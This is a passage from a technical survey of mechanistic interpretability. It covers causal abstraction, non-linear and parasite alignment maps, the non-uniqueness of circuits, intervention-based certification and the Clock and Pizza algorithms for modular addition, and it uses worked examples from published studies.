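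Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stored non-linearly. More recent papers describe the evidence against a strict linear hypothesis as growing.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If a linear map fails, the variable may be missing or the network may store it non-linearly. But we learn almost nothing when an unrestricted map succeeds, because it would have succeeded with a false hypothesis too. Many maps lie between these extremes, and nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the feature is linear, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity.

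### New names, simpler maps and untrained controls

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but the map may be impossible to learn or may fail on inputs it wasn't built for. The map for hypothesis B is an extreme case, because it is a table with a separate entry for every pair of inputs and can't be applied to an input that isn't in the table.

The Pythia maps did work on sentences that hadn't appeared in training, but the same names appeared in both the training and test sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for the test, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialised Pythia-410M. On the trained model, the non-linear map's IIA was still perfect and the linear map's was reasonably high.

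This is the best reply to the dilemma so far, because it separates a trained network from an untrained one even when the map is powerful. It also shows that testing on held-out sentences isn't strict enough. The map for the untrained model had apparently learned how particular names appear in that model's activations, and could use this on any new sentence with those names. But the evidence comes from only one task and one model size.

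Another reply is to penalize complex mappings. Researchers had the same argument about probes, since a flexible enough probe can learn a property by itself. Some proposed measuring how well the probe fits random labels, and others plotting accuracy against complexity or counting the bits needed to describe the probe. Sutter and colleagues note that the argument was never settled.

Their results give some support to penalizing complex maps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect both before and throughout Pythia-410M's training, but one- and two-layer maps became perfect only as training advanced. The size of the smallest map that works is therefore more informative than the score of the largest.

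How complex the map for B is depends on the measure. The map has nearly a million entries, but its description is short: decode both inputs, work out B's answer, and choose unused activations that produce it. A penalty based on description length would mainly affect complicated algorithms, and B is simple. A penalty based on the number of layers might affect B more, since the decoding may be difficult for a network to compute.

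*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines representations more strictly, allowing only linear maps that never make a vector longer and so can't amplify a faint signal. This rules out tables like the one for B, but it also excludes any variable that a network really stores non-linearly.

Researchers can also use an untrained network as a control by fitting the same kind of map to a trained network and to a copy with random weights, then comparing the scores. For Pythia-410M, the linear map passes this check because it scores much higher on the trained network. The eight-layer map fails because it scores about 100% on both.

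The control has two weaknesses. First, an untrained network can score higher than a trained one. The 31M and 70M models both scored higher before training, possibly because the activations of small models bunch together late in training and become harder to tell apart. Second, a low score on the control may only mean that the researcher stopped training the map too early. On the untrained 31M model, the map's error stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 training steps and then suddenly dropped. Someone who stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that the algorithm didn't fit the untrained network, and that the control had worked.

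### Does a rock run programs?

Philosophers have discussed a version of this problem for decades. Under early accounts, a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the steps match. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this definition makes the idea of carrying out a computation trivial, because such a mapping is too easy to find.

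Suppose a computation goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock warming in the sun also changes slightly from one second to the next. If we call its first and third states A and its second and fourth states B, then the rock has carried out the computation. The same method works for any finite sequence, as long as there are enough states to label.

David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also preserve causal structure. On his account, a computation's state has several components, each component must correspond to a part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. The labels on the rock record only what happened, not what the rock would have done if one of its parts had been different.

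Causal abstraction similarly requires each variable to have its own part of the network and to respond correctly to interventions. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that this isn't enough if the parts can be any coordinates. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones.

They consider two ways to block it: restricting what counts as a part, or adding an independent account of what the parts represent. But they are also inclined to accept the result, at least for a single, precisely defined behaviour, because the map gives an experimenter real control. With the map for B, one can change y + z without changing x, and the network's output will change as B predicts. On one influential view of causal explanation, a good explanation provides this kind of control.

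However, a map for any other algorithm that gets the sums right gives the same control over the same adder. The control is real, but it depends on computation done by the map, so it isn't evidence that the network adds y and z first.

Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise that many people will share this intuition, and they describe a circuit that illustrates it. The circuit solves the equality task in one step from all four inputs and stores the answer in D2. It also records in D1 whether the first pair match, but nothing uses D1. We can define a new variable, B2, as "D1 equals D2". B2 is then 1 exactly when the second pair match. For example, if the first pair match and the second pair don't, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B2 is 0. Described in terms of D1 and B2, the circuit fits an algorithm that compares each pair separately and then compares the results.

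It seems wrong to say the circuit works this way. To change the result for the first pair alone, an experimenter has to replace the rule that computes D2, because setting D2 to a fixed value would also remove the influence of the second pair. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that we can't determine from exact agreement under interventions where the low-level model represents each high-level variable.

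Geiger, Harding and Icard argue for restricting the map because they want to predict how a system will handle new inputs. Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces. If she really compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also be able to solve it with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. A map that relies on accidental features of the original inputs gives no reason to expect her to succeed with arrows, while one that uses the system's own way of storing information might. They think this could justify linear maps for neural networks, and they cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. They also expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks.

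They also note that Sutter and colleagues had difficulty finding the maps that the theorem guarantees. This is true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but the maps for the two equalities were nearly perfect.

### A linear map through a dormant pathway

The theorem doesn't apply when the map is restricted to linear functions, but a high IIA can still be misleading. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" in which swapping the component of an activation along a single direction changes the output through a pathway that is normally inactive.

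A network with three hidden units is enough to show it. Its input is a number x, its units are D = x, E = 0 and F = x, and its output is 2E + F. The network gets its answer from F. Nothing reads D, and E is zero on every input. Suppose someone claims that the direction D + E carries x, and tests this with a base of 1 and a source of 5:

- On the base, D + E = 1 and D − E = 1.
- On the source, D + E = 5.
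- After the swap, D + E = 5 and D − E = 1, so D = 3 and E = 2.

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the claim predicts, and the prediction also holds for every other base and source. But swapping D alone or E alone has no effect. Swapping the combined direction works because D differs between the inputs and E can change the output, so the swap uses the difference in D to change E.

Makelov and colleagues argued that such a direction doesn't faithfully describe the network, because it relies on the null space, the part of the activations that doesn't affect the output and here contains D. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that using the null space isn't wrong in itself. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) summarise the reply in *Parasite Features*: a network may store a variable along a direction that later layers read only in part.

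A simple example supports the reply. Let a network have two units, D = x and F = x, and let its output be F. Both units store x, so D + F is a natural place to look for it, even though nothing reads D. Swapping D + F from a source of 5 into a base of 1, with D − F kept at 0, gives D = 5 and F = 5. The network has these same activations when x is 5, so including D in the direction does no harm.

In the first network, by contrast, the swap gave D = 3 and E = 2, and no input produces those values. Both sides therefore have a point. A direction can include unread activations and still be a good description of the network, but a swap that wakes up a dormant unit is poor evidence about how the network normally works. Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions may depend on how researchers evaluate the swaps and on which definition of causation they use. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both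 the reply and the published version of the original paper.)

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found that this kind of error can occur without an unread part or a dormant part. To produce it, a linear map needs only one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, and the network may use both. They call the result a parasite feature if the two directions are unrelated in the network's normal computation.

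Their first example is the deliberately absurd hypothesis that a language model writes "is" or "are" depending on the subject's gender, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". Suppose one direction, g, is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and another, n, makes the model write "is" when negative and "are" when positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each.

The coordinates can also be g and n − 2g. In a sentence about a man, g and n are both −1, so n − 2g is −1 + 2 = 1. If g is replaced with its value from a sentence about a woman, +1, while n − 2g stays at 1, then n becomes 3 and the model writes "are". Changing g also changes n because of the choice of coordinates, even though the network itself never connected gender with number.

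Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can do this whenever the inputs form two groups along the first direction that are tight enough relative to how far the swap has to push the activations along the second. The two directions can even be perpendicular. They prove a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions because a rotation can't amplify a difference.

They tested this with maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map rotated the activations and then applied an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates. In Pythia-1B, such maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number on held-out sentences. Rotations alone had some effect but couldn't make gender control the verb's number consistently.

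This example would fool nobody, because the model's ordinary outputs already refute the hypothesis. The second example is more worrying because the hypothesis is sensible. A published benchmark included the hypothesis that models add two-digit numbers with a carry variable, as people do on paper, but attempts to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B with rotations had failed. The ones digits add up to more than 9 in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29. If the hypothesis is right, copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 81.

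The slightly more flexible map made this work well on held-out sums, which could easily have been reported as evidence that rotations were too restrictive and that the carry variable had now been found. Sutter, Yao and colleagues instead moved sums to points throughout the two-dimensional space that the map had learned and recorded how the answers changed. Where an ordinary sum lay along one diagonal showed whether there was a carry, but moving it along the perpendicular diagonal added 10 to the answer or subtracted 10. When they ran the same test on real subject-verb agreement in number, the ordinary sentences already lay in the region that produced the right verb.

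They also removed the two dimensions altogether. The model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. If the model depended on these dimensions for carrying, accuracy should have fallen much further. They acknowledge that other components might have compensated, so the ablation is strong but not conclusive evidence of a parasite.

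The usual safeguards offer limited protection here. Both parasites worked on held-out data, because the directions for gender, verb number and carrying also apply to new inputs. An untrained network might be a poor control because it may have no direction that reliably steers the answer, which would make the parasite look like something the model had learned. Checking for unnatural activations can also fail, because the swap may produce activations that the model has on other inputs.

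It is also hard to say exactly when two directions are unrelated. Sutter, Yao and colleagues offer two signs. Either the features have no causal connection in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't affect the model's response to the other. Gender and verb number are easy to classify this way. A carry and a change of 10 in the answer are related in arithmetic, so for addition the researchers had to rely on the geometry and the ablation. Even then, they showed only that this map didn't find a carry variable. Llama might still store one non-linearly.

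## Whether the evidence singles out one explanation

A sensible restriction on the alignment map rules out many false hypotheses, but several hypotheses can still pass the same tests. A hypothesis is valid relative to a set of tests if it passes all of them. The evidence identifies that hypothesis only if every other candidate fails at least one test.

In the first adder, for example, the hypotheses "x and y first" and "y and z first" both pass the swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3), so that test doesn't single out either. The swap from (10, 20, 30) distinguishes them.

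Some explanations can't be told apart by any of the permitted tests, and a set of such explanations is called an equivalence class. For example, one explanation might have a variable equal to x + y, while another has a variable equal to 2(x + y) and halves it afterwards. The two make the same predictions once we adjust the alignment map, and most people would count them as one explanation. Identifiability is the question of whether the evidence, with the stated assumptions, leaves only one explanation or one equivalence class.

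The evidence often fits more than one explanation, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for this. In underspecification, there is too little data to decide among such a flexible set of candidate explanations. In overdetermination, the network has several routes to the answer, each sufficient by itself. The paper's title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead fish.

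Suppose two units both copy the input bit p, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing just one of the units, whichever it is, gets every answer right. A researcher who finds one such circuit and calls it "the circuit" is wrong, and testing more ordinary inputs won't reveal the mistake. The researcher can discover it by setting each unit to 1 in turn while p is 0, because the output changes both times.

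### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that the usual criteria allow in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. It has two hidden layers of three units each. They searched it in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible subnetwork on its own, with everything else removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each unit in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found an average of 535.8 consistent labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.
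- **Algorithm first.** They wrote down two algorithms for XOR and searched for units that could carry the intermediate steps. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, and each algorithm had at least one.

The criteria did rule out most candidate formulas for a second XOR network. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas that compute XOR, and only four had a valid alignment.

Some of the differences counted in the huge totals are very small. One circuit in the second network had 24 consistent labellings, two of which agree about every hidden unit. In both, one hidden unit, U, is 1 when the two inputs are equal, and another, V, is 1 unless both inputs are 1. The output is "not U" in one labelling and "V and not U" in the other.

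| Inputs | U | V | "not U" | "V and not U" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No ordinary input sets both units to 0, so activations on ordinary inputs can't separate the two labellings. An interchange intervention with base (1, 1) and source (0, 1) can, because swapping U leaves both units at 0, where the labellings predict different outputs. Some of the 45,500 labellings of the first network may have passed the circuit-first criterion only because it never changes an internal state. But the 159 alignments had already passed every interchange intervention on a single variable, so such interventions don't always single out one explanation.

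The number of explanations also grew with the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of valid alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

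They acknowledge that these are toy networks and that the problem might not appear in large language models, but they think anyone who believes it disappears has to show why. They found that it persisted in a somewhat larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. The last few layers of that network alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Different circuits in language models

Finding two good circuits is enough to show that neither is unique, even though nobody can list every circuit in a language model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in GPT-2, on sentences like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi. They used gradient descent to find a small set of connections that does the task when all others are zeroed. Then they searched again with a penalty for reusing any connection from the first set.

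The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the total, and shared only 96. Both got every sentence right. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of just three connections, and when they excluded any one of those connections, the search still found other good circuits.

It is less clear whether GPT-2 uses all these circuits in ordinary runs. The search picked connections that work when everything else is set to zero, which never happens in normal use, so it may have assembled some circuits that the intact model doesn't rely on. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit's connections from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46% even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remained, so the second circuit evidently didn't simply take over. Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits are still meaningful and causally relevant, but that none of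 them is *the* mechanism for the task.

Circuits with different connections may also be versions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence. They used common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others, and the circuits looked specialised. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most conditions kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and interchange interventions between common and rare tokens worked.

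Even repeated runs with the same kind of token produced different circuits, which suggests that the search returns a somewhat arbitrary member of a class of equivalent circuits. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected two mechanisms. They didn't look for differences between token positions or inside a component, so the circuits could still differ in those ways.

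A small pilot study suggests that uniqueness also depends on how easily the answer changes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked small language models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer often changed from Scar to Simba when Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a question asking who the main character is. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question.

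For many questions, two subsets of neurons with no overlap could each make the model prefer the wrong answer. This happened on 13 of 15 questions where the model had a modest preference for the right answer, and on 4 of 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between modest and stronger preferences after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data.

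### What to do with the survivors

One response is to accept any explanation that predicts well enough. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. Méloux and colleagues consider this approach reasonable if researchers say what they want the explanation for.

Another option is to add requirements that an explanation must meet. Simplicity is the obvious one, but in Méloux and colleagues' experiments it did not narrow the explanations to one, and they doubt that having one more unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Simplicity can't decide between the two copies of p, because the two one-unit circuits are the same size and swapping the units turns one into the other. A better requirement is that an explanation account for the parts it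 leaves out, as the full definition of causal abstraction requires. That would reject both one-unit circuits and accept a circuit that includes both copies. Méloux and colleagues also favour judging explanations by several criteria together.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole class of explanations that fit the evidence, much as a statistician reports a range instead of a single estimate. A list of 45,500 labelled circuits would be useless to most readers, but a researcher could report what the circuits have in common.

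*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* gives a method for working with such classes without describing the algorithm. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this for two networks, a researcher makes variants of each by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour. If the second network's activations resemble the first's about as closely as those of the first's variants do, the two networks probably share an interpretation.

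The method worked on a task with known answers, in which networks check whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. The test set had 100 networks for each of six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 when compared with one another and 0.01 when compared with the counting algorithms. But a high score doesn't identify the shared algorithm, and the researcher has to know beforehand which parts of each network don't matter.

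### Choosing interventions on which rivals disagree

If two explanations predict the same result, running the experiment can't help us choose between them. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, therefore select only experiments on which the surviving candidates disagree. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Start with every candidate that fits the observed data.
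2. Give each possible intervention a cost, and set a limit on the cost.
3. Find the cheapest intervention within the limit on which at least two candidates disagree.
4. Run it on the network and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no intervention within the limit separates the survivors.

For the adder, this procedure would skip the source (4, 5, 6) and go straight to one like (10, 20, 30).

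The guarantee is easy to prove. If the true explanation is among the candidates, it is never discarded, because it never makes a wrong prediction. When the procedure stops, all the remaining candidates agree on every intervention within the limit. The true explanation is one of them, so they all predict those interventions correctly, and we can use any of them for that purpose. We can check that they agree without knowing which one is true.

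Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on networks that take three handwritten digits as input. The first digit is a pointer, which selects the left digit if it is below 5 and the right digit otherwise. The network should answer yes if the selected digit is 5 or more. The digits are coloured, and in the observed images large digits are close to red and small ones close to green. A network can therefore get every answer right from either the shapes or the colours.

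Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 such pictures made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape rule's on 26% of the edits, because the networks had learned to use colour.

For the main experiment, Khanzadeh and colleagues used 18 networks with a separate unit for what the network perceives of each digit. The candidates differed in how much each of these units depends on shape and colour. An intervention could recolour a digit, with a penalty equal to the change in hue, or replace it with a digit of the other size, with a penalty of 1. Hue runs from 0 (green) to 1 (red), and answers within 0.05 in probability counted as agreement.

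With a cost limit of 0.5, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image on the 15 networks that the candidates could describe. Its total cost was 4.0, compared with 33.9 for random interventions with the same stopping rule. Choosing at random among interventions on which candidates disagreed gave a total cost of 5.3, so most of the reduction comes from skipping uninformative tests.

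Khanzadeh and colleagues checked each result against every permitted intervention. The guarantee held in all 1,728 runs where the candidates included the true explanation. On about 4% of images, the observed data had wrongly excluded the true explanation, and 12% of the certificates issued for those images were false.

Every candidate explanation is wrong for three networks. These networks read the pointer through a separate route, and the unit that supposedly holds the pointer has no effect on the answer. Yet every candidate predicts that changing this unit can change which digit the network selects. Because the candidates agree, nothing in the procedure leads it to test this prediction.

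When Khanzadeh and colleagues allowed interventions on that unit and raised the cost limit to 1, 97% of the runs ended with a false certificate. When they allowed only recolouring and replacement at the lower limit, the certificates for the same networks were correct. The surviving explanations correctly described how the networks respond to edited images but got the mechanism wrong.

They recommend adding random interventions at the end, including ones on which the candidates agree. Twenty of these refuted 69% of the false certificates, roughly what one would expect if the surviving candidates were wrong on 6% of interventions. At that rate, about 50 would catch 95% of them. Passing these checks still doesn't prove that the correct explanation is among the candidates.

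This remedy is hard to apply to a language model. The experiment relied on knowing which unit holds each digit, and on a list of candidates that a computer could search completely. In a language model, someone would first have to learn the alignment, which raises again the question of how flexible the map may be. Finding the useful intervention that takes the fewest resources can also take exponential time.

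### Three levels of causal evidence

Two position papers from 2026 discuss the gap between what researchers test and what they claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which separates questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests unless a specially written prompt (a jailbreak) gets past its training.

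| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | We can decode refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
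| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the jailbreak worked, what change would have caused a refusal? | This change would have caused a refusal on this run | The same change will work on other prompts |

Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher level. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. The result depends on how they classified ordinary verbs. For example, they treated "encodes" as a possible counterfactual claim, but an author may have meant only that a probe can find the information.

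They also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for claims about activations, since an experimenter can make the change and rerun the prompt. It is fairer for claims about concepts, such as what the model would have done if it had recognised a request as harmful, because testing those requires knowing which activations carry the concept.

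Evidence at the right level does not by itself single out one explanation. Patching can show that one component can change the answer, but another component might be able to do the same. Joshi and colleagues point out that evidence can still determine a particular quantity without determining the whole explanation, as long as every explanation that fits the evidence gives that quantity the same value.

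### An audit of stated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in their paper *Position* that researchers who make causal claims should state the assumptions that rule out rival explanations. For an alignment found by DAS, one such assumption is that the search has found a real correspondence rather than an artefact of the optimisation. They contend that a high IIA is often presented as if it established this.

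They audited two sets of papers and found no section dedicated to such assumptions in either:

| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10, chosen deliberately | 30 |
| Coders | 1 | 2 |
| What they read | abstracts, with searches of the main text | titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year |
| Papers with a dedicated section | 0 | 0 |
| Papers offering a test score in place of stated assumptions | 5, and 3 more in part | 19 to 26, depending on the rule |

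The zero in the second audit is weak evidence, because a coder who reads only the abstract can't see whether the paper has such a section. The first audit looked at main texts, but only for ten papers, and six of those discussed their assumptions in part. The two coders in the second audit also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions, with an agreement score of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu accept that the audits can't show how common the problem is in the field. They think the low agreement supports their case, since clearly stated assumptions would have been easier to code.

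Lin and Liu propose that researchers include a section in which they say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it, list its assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain what changes if the assumptions fail. This wouldn't eliminate any rival explanations by itself, but it would help other researchers see where to look for them. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate.

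### Useful results without a unique explanation

Many interpretability results are useful even though nobody has ruled out other explanations. Researchers can make a model refuse more often by adding a vector to its activations, and concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve. Some researchers therefore want to judge interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks, and see no need to establish a single true mechanism.

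Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task may not last. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of text. These cases show that useful results can fail under new conditions, but not that a search for identifiable explanations would have prevented the failures. There is little evidence either way for language models.

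The coloured digits give more direct evidence, on a small scale. Whether a network reads shape or colour doesn't matter for pictures in which colour follows size, so insisting on a unique explanation there would be a waste of effort. But it matters a great deal for a picture with a green 9, and no number of ordinary pictures would have settled which of the two the network reads. The objection is therefore right whenever the remaining explanations agree about the cases we care about. Khanzadeh and colleagues' certificate is a way to check for that agreement without requiring that only one explanation remain.

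It is harder to check when nobody can specify the relevant cases in advance, as with jailbreaks that don't exist yet. The objection also doesn't cover claims about the mechanism itself. Someone who adds a vector to make a model refuse more often needs to know only that it works on the prompts in question. To claim that the vector is how the model represents refusal, they also need evidence against rival explanations, which Wu and colleagues sought when they compared explanations of group-operation networks.

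## How far a tested claim extends to other inputs and other networks

Researchers test a mechanistic hypothesis on some inputs to one network, but they usually want to apply the result to other inputs, and often to other networks. Generalizing to other inputs and generalizing to other networks require separate evidence, because a hypothesis can hold on every input to one network and fail in a retrained copy, or hold in many networks but only for certain inputs.

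### Two inputs that are always equal

A small example shows what can go wrong when a claim is tested on limited inputs. A network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. Unit x3 copies x1, unit x4 copies x2, and the output x5 copies x3, so the output depends only on x1. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, so the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Someone proposes an algorithm with three variables, in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. The alignment map places Y1 in x2, Y2 in x3 and Y3 in x5, so under this hypothesis, x2 causes the output.

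| Input (x1, x2) | Intervention | Network: x2, x3, x5 | Algorithm: Y1, Y2, Y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | none | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (0, 0) | set x3 and Y2 to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | set x3 and Y2 to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | none | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The hypothesis is right in the first four rows, so it counts as a valid abstraction when the inputs are equal. It fails on (1, 0), where the network outputs 1 and the algorithm predicts 0.

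The puzzle's author concludes that causal abstraction can misrepresent a mechanism. On this view, the hypothesis named the wrong cause, so it was already wrong on (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the new input only exposed the mistake.

Others replied that every such claim needs assumptions about the inputs. However many inputs a hypothesis fits, another network could behave identically on all of them and differently on another, such as an adder that is off by one only when x is 10. They would accept explanations that hold only on a narrow range of inputs if they state the condition, here x1 = x2. The author agreed that the condition makes the predictions correct, but not that it makes the explanation good.

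The claim that the output equals the value the two inputs share is true as long as the condition is stated. But the permitted tests give no reason to name x2 rather than x1 as the cause. An experimenter can find out which it is by changing one input alone, as Khanzadeh and colleagues did with the coloured digits, even if the resulting input never occurs naturally.

### Finding the inputs that an explanation covers

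Often nobody knows the right condition in advance. The BERT study found a set of sentences on which its hypothesis worked perfectly, but gave no way to tell whether a new sentence belonged to it. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turn that idea into a procedure:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS.
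3. Link two inputs if swapping between them gives the predicted result in both directions. Then search for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

The first test of the method used a GPT-2 model trained to evaluate the formula (A and B) or C, where A, B and C are simple comparisons between tokens. The starting hypothesis, that a certain place in layer 7 holds the final answer, was deliberately too crude. Its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was about 78%.

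The two buckets showed why. "A and B" was almost always false in one, so the answer was C, and almost always true in the other, so the answer was true whatever C was. Swaps worked within each bucket and mostly failed between them, as one would expect if this place holds only C. If A, B and C are independent and each true half the time, a place that holds exactly C would score 81%, close to the measured score.

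The difference between the buckets also suggests what the hypothesis is missing. Li and colleagues added "A and B" as a variable, found a place in the network that partly matched it, and repeated the procedure, which separated A from B. They concluded that the network computes (A and B) or C rather than the equivalent formula (A or C) and (B or C).

They then tried two pretrained models:

- **Who filled the cup?** Gemma-2-2B reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answers a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that it finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were linked, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one. A rule based on position alone picked out inputs with an IIA of 90%. A classifier that used the model's internal features reached 98%.
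- **Which language?** In Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for directions that carry the language of a city separately from its country, continent and time zone. The IIA was only 14.3%. English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities formed groups with an IIA of about 98%, and the other cities had a very low score.

The 98% for cities is weaker evidence than it looks, because swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, and so a direction with no information about language could also pass. Li and colleagues interpret the result as a failure of the alignment, which seems right. The BERT study's rule that each set must include a predicted change would be useful here.

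The method can divide only the inputs the researcher supplies. In the puzzle, if the researcher supplied only (0, 0) and (1, 1), both would fall into one perfect bucket and the researcher would not notice the wrong cause. Li and colleagues also note that the researcher must supply the task and a starting hypothesis, and that they mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted circuits from different variants of the same task and found that a circuit for one variant often failed on another. For some pairs of variants, including some where the task was to choose between two names, each circuit failed on the other's variant. That is good evidence of more than one mechanism. It is better evidence than the overlap between the circuits' connections, which differed only modestly. The median overlap was 45%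 for pairs that failed in both directions and 54% or 55% for the other pairs.

By contrast, the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found for common and rare tokens did transfer, and their smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave the same result. They also found that accuracy can rise by as much as 85 percentage points if the experimenter keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, instead of only the connections that the search selected. A circuit may then appear to transfer because of connections that are not part of it.

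### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is the best-studied case for generalisation between networks. Numbers wrap round as hours do on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. Researchers usually train small networks with a prime modulus such as 59 instead of 12.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does this. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method the Clock. The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a fixed angle. It then adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

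cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

A similar formula gives the sine. Each candidate answer c gets the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest for the correct answer. With 12 numbers, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their angles add up to 420°, which is 60° past a full turn, the position of 2.

Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks can learn another method, the Pizza, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction 210°, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 lies at 30°, on the opposite side of the centre. Both pairs sum to 2, and the midpoints of all pairs that sum to 2 lie on this one line. The score for c becomes

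|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm weak when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. For example, modulo 12, the pairs in 4 + 10 = 2 and 1 + 7 = 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't distinguish them. Real networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of w. In one network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

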